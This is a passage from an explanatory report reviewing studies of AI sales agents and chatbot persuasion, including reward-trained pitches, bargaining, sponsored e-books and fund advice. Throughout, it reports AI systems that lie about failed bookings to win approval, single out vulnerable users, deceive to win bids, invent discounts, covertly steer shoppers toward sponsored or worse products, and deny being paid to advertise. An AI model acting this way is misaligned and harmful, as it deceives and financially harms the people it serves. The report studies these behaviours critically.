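For Llama, the matching pairs are 6.26 with 5.7% and 5.93 with 14.0%. "Sales" here measures only how often the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's pitch for the same product. A gain of 6.26 means that it won 56.26% of these contests, compared with the 50% expected if the two pitches were equally persuasive. Total sales couldn't rise, because every customer bought exactly one item.

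Llama's 14.0% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches per 1,024 to about 27, and Qwen's 57.1% rise is from about 9 to about 15. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If the pitches are independent, Llama's rise of 0.32 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.7, and Qwen's rise of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.5. El and Zou based their error figures on repeating the GPT-4o check three times, which doesn't capture random variation in the pitches the model wrote. Even among those repeats, two of the three checks gave 2.54% for Llama both before training and after text feedback.

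The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The rate of misrepresentation again rose in all four comparisons, by between 6.0% and 46.7% in relative terms. The largest increase was Llama's, from 2.44% to 3.58%.

The results don't show that misrepresentation caused the increase in sales. Qwen had the larger relative rise in misrepresentation with the first set of customers, yet its win rate barely changed. For Llama with text feedback, the additional misleading pitches were 0.32% of the total. Even if all of them had won contests in which they would otherwise have had an even chance, they would have accounted for only 0.16 points of the 5.93-point gain in win rate. Nearly all of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not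 flag. Some of those may still have been misleading, because GPT-4o was asked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than simply whether it contradicted the product description. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but a sample of 20 is too small to show how many misleading pitches it missed.

El and Zou also tested whether the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. Thirty-eight paid participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The stated odds of such a result by chance are about 1 in 6,000, but that calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. Each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. At Llama's rate of 2.60%,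 one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. The human test is therefore evidence that training made the pitches more appealing, but it provides little evidence about whether people are persuaded by false ones.

If a rival trained its model equally well, the contests would return to 50–50, as in the kettle market when all ten extra sales come from other shops, but any added misrepresentation would remain, now in both sellers' pitches. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom" on these grounds, but their experiments didn't simulate one, because both pitches in each training contest came from the same model and no seller responded to a competitor's tactics over time.

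Other tests suggest that the direction of the effect can vary too. After the models were trained to win likes on social media, the share of posts with invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

### Other experiments that reward results

An older experiment produced much more extreme behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by asking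 whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

The model also learned to single out susceptible users. Williams and colleagues set up therapy-like conversations in which as few as 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. It recognized those users from background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a company reviewing 100 random conversations would expect to see two with susceptible users and have a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

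The researchers built these scenarios so that honesty would score badly, and they wrote gullibility or dependence into the susceptible users' backgrounds, whereas real shoppers give weaker clues. The experiment still shows that the average rate of deception can be low, like the one El and Zou measured, even when the rate for a small group is high.

The closest later result comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which AI buyers and sellers haggled over goods such as rice and soap by exchanging messages and price offers. Each side had a private price limit, and a deal was always possible. An AI judge scored honesty about that limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Five models not trained for the task, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both limits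 and the other side didn't. Even so, sellers with the extra knowledge got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for bargaining profit. In several versions of the training, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, prices moved in the seller's favor and total welfare fell below that of the untrained pair. In this game, welfare is lost only when the two sides fail to agree, so tougher bargaining prevented trades that would have benefited both. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding profit can reduce honesty. But hiding one's price limit is normal in haggling, and a model that does so may not lie about what a product is made of.

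Models can also become less honest without being retrained. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts from an AI client that saw only their statements. After a contest, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions, much as a marketing team might edit a sales agent's prompt after reading chats that didn't lead to a sale. With no mention of deception in its instructions, GPT-5 increased its win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing something deceptive rose from 64% to 78%.

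Agents told to favor honesty could also win, but they still weren't truthful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest this way, yet about 40% of its turns contained deception, and it made more deceptive claims per contest than it did without the honesty guidance. Even before revision, at least 84% of single bids contained a falsehood, compared with 1% to 3% of El and Zou's pitches. The studies used different judges and definitions, but the situation probably matters too, because a bidder that can't meet the client's needs has to mislead to win, while a model describing a decent watch case has plenty of true selling points to use.

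Rewarding profit can also teach useful skills. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to haggle with several simulated buyers over similar products, and rewarded it only for total profit. It matched or beat much larger models on profit. It also learned to direct products to the buyers who valued them most, though it wasn't directly rewarded for doing so. They measured profit, matching and rule-following but not false statements, so the study doesn't show how honest the model was.

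### Telling a model to sell

Most shops will instruct a model before they train one. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the same invented product facts and customer questions under two sets of instructions. One described a truthful general assistant. The other described a responsible sales representative who should recommend a suitable product, answer the objection and propose a next step. The model had no tools for taking orders or making bookings. Five scenarios produced a complete pair of replies:

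| Outcome | General assistant | Sales representative |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a concrete next step | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Offered an action it couldn't perform | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Clearly chose the right product | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

As a sales representative, the model offered to ship a cable and hold a venue, though it could do neither. In another scenario, a customer who might outgrow an office after six months asked about two leases. The sales version recommended the 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower, while the assistant version didn't recommend either.

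Five pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even the largest difference, in next steps, has a p-value of 0.25, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large a quarter of the time. Tannenbaum also ran each scenario only once and coded the replies without hiding which instructions had produced them. Still, the examples show a practical danger in prompting a model to sell, because it can learn to talk like a salesperson without gaining a salesperson's ability to deliver.

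Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, a specialized sales agent, so it benefits if general models look like poor sellers. But training on sales conversations doesn't necessarily make false claims more common. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a company-authored field study, found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's audited turns, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model.

### How the simulated customer changes the score

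Developers also use simulated customers to rank sales agents. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, built SalesLLM, a benchmark of 1,805 sales scenarios in Chinese and English. Half of a model's score reflects the customer's intention to buy at the end, and half reflects selling skill, as judged by another model. Su and colleagues ran 15 models against two simulated customers. One was GPT-4o, and the other was CustomerLM, a smaller model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers.

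The choice of customer reordered the ranking, as these Chinese-language results show:

| Model selling | Score with GPT-4o as customer | Score with CustomerLM as customer |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 6.01 (8th) | 7.14 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 (tied 1st) | 7.03 (2nd) |
| Gemini-3-pro | 6.52 (3rd) | 5.93 (tied 6th) |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.48 (5th) | 5.55 (14th) |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One reason is that models trained as helpful assistants play customers unrealistically. GPT-4o took on the salesperson's role in 17.4% of its turns as the customer, and CustomerLM did so in 8.8%.

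The two customers also reacted differently to pressure. In one conversation, a customer asked for time to think, and the sales agent responded with a limited-time discount, claims about other buyers and a warning about scarcity. CustomerLM went from politely putting off the decision to refusing outright, whereas GPT-4o tended to respond politely to such pressure. A company that trained its agent against the politer customer could end up with a pushy agent, because the training wouldn't penalize pushiness. Su and colleagues also saw agents invent discounts that their instructions didn't allow. An invented discount might raise an agent's benchmark score, but a real shop would have to honor it or disappoint the customer.

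*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13,680 attempts to sell Samsung phones to resistant customers, such as a loyal Apple user and a business owner afraid of downtime. In the basic version, conversion ranged from 24.2% with Llama-3.1-8B to 72.6% with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The same model wrote both sides of each conversation, so a high rate could mean a skilled seller or a customer who gives in easily. Teja and colleagues favor the second explanation for Phi and chose Llama for their main experiments. Real online shops convert about 3.3% of visits. Shop visits differ from sales conversations, but the gap is still a reason not to treat simulated conversion rates as forecasts.

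### What simulated buyers can and can't show

Researchers can use simulations to test two versions of a sales agent on the same simulated customer, repeat the test thousands of times, and look for manipulation without exposing real people to it. The results can show that a training method can produce dishonest behavior, and under which rewards. They are much weaker evidence of how often real companies' agents will deceive people or how much money shoppers will lose.

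The main gap in this evidence is what happens after the sale. El and Zou's customers spent no money, never received the watch case and couldn't warn others that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and penalize invented claims, which would make deception less rewarding in training. Deception could also be more rewarding with real users, since a false claim they can't check may go unpunished for years.

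*What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with RetailSim, a simulated market that runs from the sales pitch through questions, purchase and complaints to a product review. The simulation reproduced some familiar economic patterns, including lower demand at higher prices. Human raters gave the sales scripts average scores between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the model. The conversations after purchase, which matter most for detecting the consequences of a lie, scored between 2.9 and 4.1. RetailSim assigns each buyer a problem, such as a late delivery or a product that is "not as described", so a seller who lies won't necessarily get more complaints than an honest one. The simulation therefore can't yet show whether dishonesty is profitable in the long run.

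El and Zou point out that when AI agents do the shopping, a sales agent trained on AI customers is practicing on the kind of buyer it will meet. This holds only if the simulated customers behave like real buying agents. El and Zou's simulated customers had only the two pitches to go on, while a buying agent with web access could check the silicone claim against the manufacturer's specifications.

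## Controlled experiments: how far AI changes what shoppers choose

Since 2024, researchers have tested how people with their own tastes and money respond to a sales agent, which simulated customers can't show. They randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare what each group chooses.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 528 people in the UK chose between two Haruki Murakami novels after a ten-minute chat with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to favor one of the novels subtly and not to lie. *Norwegian Wood* was chosen by 70% of participants when the assistant favored it, and by 34% when the assistant favored *Kafka on the Shore*. Which book the assistant favored therefore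 decided the choice of about one person in three. However, participants didn't buy the books, and they had fewer options than they would in a real shop.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi and colleagues gave their 2,012 e-book readers a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants said what they liked and picked one book to receive. In the chat versions, the model looked up five books at a time that fitted the request, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. The search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. Someone who picked at random would therefore choose a sponsored book 20% of the time.

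| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
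| Chat told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is an average over participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

Switching from a search page to a chat made little difference on its own. The 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but instructing the AI to persuade added another 34.4 points. This large effect suggests the risk of letting advertisers influence the answer itself on a platform such as ChatGPT, where ads appear below the answer.

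With persuasion, sponsored titles made up a fifth of the books on view but received 61.2% of the choices, so each was about six times as likely to be chosen as an unsponsored one. Because every participant picked exactly one book, this gain came at the expense of the unsponsored titles, whose share fell from 73.2% with placement alone to 38.8% with persuasion. A publisher would pay well for that advantage, but if every publisher bought the same promotion, the advantage would disappear and the platform would keep the fees.

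The models promoted sponsored books mostly without making clearly false claims. Salvi and colleagues had three AI models label the tactics in each book description, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Clearly false claims were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. Plausible claims that could not be checked against the catalogue, such as those about a book's critical reception, were 43 points more common, and links to the reader's stated tastes were 65 points more common. Checking for contradictions with the catalogue would miss most of this persuasion.

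The models also talked down unsponsored books, attaching caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often and giving them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than anything the models said in its favor. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, but it suggests that a model can steer shoppers away from a suitable option without saying anything false about it.

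### Whether the steered readers were worse off

Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those in the persuasion conditions kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots actually convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with a recommendation would have taken the dollar.

The design also limited how much readers could lose by being steered. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average, and all five books in a batch fitted what the reader had asked for. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so a reader steered from one well-liked thriller to another may lose very little. A real platform would promote whichever books earned it the most money, and these might not be as good.

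The dollar test also misses many possible losses. If a reader would value one book at $6 and the chatbot steers her to another that she values at $3, she loses $3 in value but turns down the dollar either way. The test detects a loss only when the book someone ends up with is worth less than $1 to them and the alternative was worth more. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar even though the average book cost $7.40, so most of them had chosen a book they probably would not have bought.

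There is also a dispute over whether to count readers' preferences from before or after the persuasion. Readers decided whether to keep the book just minutes after a chatbot had praised it, so their choice reflects their tastes after the persuasion. People who used the chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them or more likely to expect to read it.

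When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Some may have decided the advice was unreliable, and others may have been annoyed. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only placed sponsored books first, so much of the fall seems to come from learning that a chatbot had promoted anything at all.

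Together, the findings show that a chatbot can redirect a large share of sales without making most buyers immediately regret their choice. That is a serious transfer of income for publishers. Readers could each lose anywhere from nothing to a few dollars, and this experiment can't narrow that range because nobody can say which novel a person should have chosen.

### When one choice is plainly worse

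Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by using products that anyone can rank with arithmetic. Participants in their online experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how many units, x, to invest each period, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If G stands for the index's growth over the six periods, the final values are

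Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G.

G is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends on how much a person invests and not on how the market moves. Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units and Fund B for anyone investing more. A person who invests all 100 ends up with 89.18 × G in Fund A and 91.18 × G in Fund B, so B is better whatever their attitude to risk.

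A random draw decided which fund the chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, would promote. It knew x and both sets of fees. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally for the better fund, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials, so its bad recommendations came from its instructions and not from poor arithmetic. Without any advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. With advice, the results were:

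| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional, paid by commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Most participants sent the chatbot only one message, yet its advice raised good choices by 23.6 points or cut them by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. Greubel and colleagues ran the no-advice group and the advice groups on different days, so comparisons with the no-advice group are slightly weaker than the comparison between the advice groups, where the promoted fund was assigned at random. Adjusting for differences between participants barely changed the results.

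The chatbot swayed people more than the lay advisers did, in both directions. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and less certain because only 200 investors spoke to a professional. A bank that replaced commissioned staff with a chatbot could therefore help or hurt its customers more than before, depending on what it told the chatbot to promote.

Being able to choose well alone only partly protected people from bad advice. Among people investing 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Of those investing less, only 28.1% chose correctly on their own, perhaps because they looked only at the percentage fee. A chatbot promoting the better fund helped this group most, raising that share to between 74% and 86%, depending on how the researchers presented it.

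A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if half of all chatbots promoted the better fund and half the worse one, about 61% of people would choose well, slightly fewer than with no advice. Chatbots would improve on no advice only if more than about 55% of them promoted the better fund. In practice, a fund with higher fees has more money to spend on promotion, so fewer than half of chatbots may promote the better one. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar in which insurance agents working on commission recommended strictly worse policies.

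The stakes were very small. G averages about 11, so someone who invested everything lost about 6 pence by choosing the wrong fund, and nobody could expect to lose more than about 9. On £50,000 of real savings, the same 2.2% gap would be about £1,100. People might check the arithmetic for that amount, or they might rely on the chatbot even more because the decision worries them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also decided in advance which options were bad. Their 233 participants considered hypothetical situations, some of them purchases, with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or one that was excessive for their needs. After a chat with an agent that had a hidden aim, participants moved to a harmful purchase in 61% or 62% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% after a chat with a neutral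 agent (the paper gives different figures in different places). Giving the agent a list of psychological tactics made little additional difference to people's decisions. The chatbot in the fund experiment was likewise persuasive without instructions on how to persuade.

### Spending more for the same ratings

The experiments with books and funds measured which product people chose, but not whether they spent more. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

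All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The items had similar Amazon ratings in every group, so Zac and Gal conclude that people paid more without getting better products. But ratings are a rough guide to quality, because a more expensive T-shirt might last longer, and buyers often post reviews before they could know. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because each group had only about 66 people if the split was even.

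The unmodified chatbots raised spending without being told to. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search favors items that sell in large numbers, while the chatbots favored established brands, which tend to charge more. The chatbots' wording also mattered. For example, the steering version suggested to one shopper that spending a little more on a black T-shirt might save money in the long run.

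This is better evidence than the 50% and 35% differences that Amazon and Walmart report, because random assignment made the groups comparable, but it covers a narrower question. Participants came to buy one item on a fixed budget, so the experiment measured how much they paid for it, not whether they would have bought more things or what they would have cut back on afterwards to pay for them.

### What participants had at stake

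| Experiment | What people could gain or lose | Real or hypothetical purchase | Can a wrong choice be identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two novels | Nothing | Hypothetical | No |
| E-books | A book costing about $7.40, or $1 | Real choice of a free book | Only roughly, from who took the dollar |
| Clothing | Up to €15 in cash | Real | Price yes, quality only from ratings |
| Index funds | About 9 pence at most | Real payout from invented funds | Yes, by calculation |
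| Harmful options | Nothing | Hypothetical | Yes, by the researchers' definition |

No experiment combines high stakes, a real purchase and a clear standard for a bad choice. The clothing experiment has the most realistic purchase, and the fund experiment has the clearest measure of harm. The e-book experiments are the best guide to choices from a large catalogue. Because of logistical problems discovered after data collection, Salvi and colleagues paid participants the retail price in cash instead of giving them their books. Participants had made their choices expecting a book, so this shouldn't have affected the results.

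It is hard to say whether higher stakes would weaken the effects, because the experiments measured different things. The e-book and fund experiments, where a bad choice cost little, produced very large shifts, and the clothing experiment, where people spent cash they could have kept, produced a modest one. Chatbot advice also doesn't always change what people do with money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize people chose to give to charity.

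All five experiments asked people to choose something and paid or otherwise rewarded them for taking part. Participants in the two-novel experiment couldn't skip the conversation, whereas a visitor to the coffee machine shop can close the chat after one pushy reply. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can shift people's choices between products, but very little evidence about whether it makes people buy more overall.

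### Whether people notice

Sellers have less reason to fear for their reputation if customers don't notice the steering. Only 22.3% of readers whose chatbot tried to persuade them openly reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favored, so most failures to identify those books came from not suspecting bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6%.

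The concealed version led fewer readers to a sponsored book than the open one, 40.7% compared with 61.2%. A company that tested both on sales alone would keep the open version, which is easier for customers and outside inspectors to spot. If complaints and lost customers started to cost it money, the company would have reason to prefer the concealed version. Pressure on companies to avoid visible steering could therefore reduce the total amount of steering while making what remained harder to detect.

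Participants in the two-novel experiment were much better at noticing the steering, with 61% correctly saying that the assistant had tried to influence them. Werner and colleagues had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. The steering still affected people who noticed it. Reversing its direction changed the share choosing *Norwegian Wood* by 30 percentage points among those who noticed and by 45 among those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the 15-point gap isn't necessarily the effect of noticing.

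Low trust and poor ratings don't reliably stop a bad agent either. Zac and Gal's participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and still spent more. In the fund experiment, people rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger a review. A bank could detect a gap of that size by comparing thousands of ratings, but a customer who saw only one chatbot's score of 3.75 would have little reason to worry. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants also called the manipulative agents helpful.

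### What labels change

A "Sponsored" label is the usual remedy for hidden advertising. Salvi and colleagues tested a strong version by warning participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and labeling those books throughout the chat. Participants were 5.7 percentage points less likely to choose a sponsored book than those who saw no warning or labels. The published standard errors give a plausible range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the experiment doesn't show that labels have no effect. It also compares people who took part in January with others who took part in February. But even a 12-point fall would leave most of the 34.4-point effect of persuasion in place.

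Labels did help people identify promoted books, raising the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%, but that is still low given that the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers took the label as a fact about the book without connecting it to what the chatbot was saying. The models kept persuading as before, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The label also marked only the sponsored books, while some of the most effective persuasion was faint praise and warnings about the other four.

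Disclosing a conflict of interest did no better in the fund experiment. Participants with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure. Given the statistical uncertainty, the disclosure could have raised that share by up to about 9 percentage points. Participants didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't simply discount a recommendation for that fund. A disclosure naming it might have worked better.

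Many people don't notice the label. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people do everyday tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. For example, someone asking for a diet and exercise plan might be recommended a particular calorie-tracking app, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). About half of those shown labeled ads didn't notice the label, and hardly anyone clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads directly, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

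Participants rated the more capable chatbot in the study, built on GPT-4o, as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads. Some mistook the advertising links for sources. When the ads were labeled, participants found the chatbots less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to make labels easy to overlook. But Tang and colleagues measured opinions, not purchases, and had only about 30 people in each of six groups. Holtz (2026) pointed out in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* that a sample this small may have missed real effects. Holtz is at Columbia Business School and works part-time for OpenAI, which sells ads in ChatGPT.

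Labels can affect purchases in other settings. Holtz also described a long trial on an Asian car-selling platform, where telling shoppers that AI had written a summary of reviews increased their early interest but reduced later purchases. That label disclosed who wrote the text, not who paid for it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of tests of where ads should go in AI answers, notes that researchers have done little systematic work on labeling such ads.

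So far, the evidence suggests that labels help some people notice a promotion but do little to help them judge the advice. An alternative is to restrict what firms can recommend. Greubel and colleagues propose that when two products offer the same benefits, a firm shouldn't recommend the one that always leaves the customer with less money unless it documents a reason specific to that customer. This rule could work for index funds or for the same coffee machine at two prices, but not for novels, because no calculation can show which one the reader should have bought.

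## Persuasion studies outside shopping: size, personal data and repetition

The main shopping experiments each took place in one sitting, with at most about two thousand people. Researchers studying political persuasion have tested far more people and contacted some of them again months later. Their results help show what makes a chatbot more persuasive, whether people act on what it tells them, and whether many small exposures add up.

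### How researchers express the size of an effect

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked US voters about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position moved the average answer by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This shift equals 0.36 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The conversation also shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot had argued for.

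The last figure is higher because someone who goes from neutral to mild support moves only a quarter of the way along the five-point scale but counts as a full supporter. Buying is similar, since a shopper either orders the coffee machine or doesn't. A modest change in how much people want it can produce many orders or almost none, depending on how many of them are close to buying. Nobody can convert 12 points of opinion into a number of sales without knowing that.

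### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The broadest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

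| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points out of 100) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
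| Personal data about the user | +0.4 | 8.5 |

Imitation, the method a seller would use if it trained a model on old chats that ended in a sale, had no reliable effect here. The more successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one the second model scored highest. This made Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two small models El and Zou trained, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A shop therefore needs a great many conversations with known outcomes, but not the largest model. A large platform has those conversations, and so might a company that supplies sales agents to thousands of shops.

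The way a developer trains a model can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in a test with 19,145 participants that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

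Personal data had a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial view and the reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no gain from demographic tailoring in an earlier experiment, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they cautioned that stronger models or other methods might produce one.

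This result probably doesn't carry over to shopping. In the political experiments, the researchers fixed the position, so the model could use personal data only to choose its arguments. A sales agent can also choose the product. If it knows that a visitor has four people in her household and a $550 budget, it can offer the $520 machine instead of pushing one she would never buy. It can use the same data to find her a better match or to work out the most she will pay, and the political experiments tested neither use.

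The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of its effect. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the changes that added claims often made the claims less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the highest-scoring replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

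Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. A chatbot with these settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

The false claims don't seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness didn't improve. El and Zou's figures also support this, because misleading pitches were too rare to explain the rise in sales. A shop might therefore be able to check each reply against its catalogue and delete false statements without losing many orders.

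### From opinions to money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, offered 2,888 people a £1 bonus. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, participants chose how much of it to donate to Save the Children. Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group talked with a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023.

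The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. That makes the AI about three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between them is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The AI increased the share of people who gave by 6 percentage points, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. In a shop, these would correspond to a higher conversion rate and larger orders.

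Having to type put the canvassers at a disadvantage. In a related experiment on political issues, the AI was more persuasive than experienced competitive debaters, even after they had practiced against it. It was no longer more persuasive than the debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A shop has no commercial reason to slow its chatbot down, so human sales staff who compete with it by text would face the same disadvantage.

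The shopping experiments left open whether AI can increase how much people spend or only redirect it. The donation experiment helps answer this because participants could keep the whole bonus, and the AI increased the amount they gave away. But the bonus was only £1, and they had just received it. Someone deciding whether to spend $520 of her savings has much more reason to resist.

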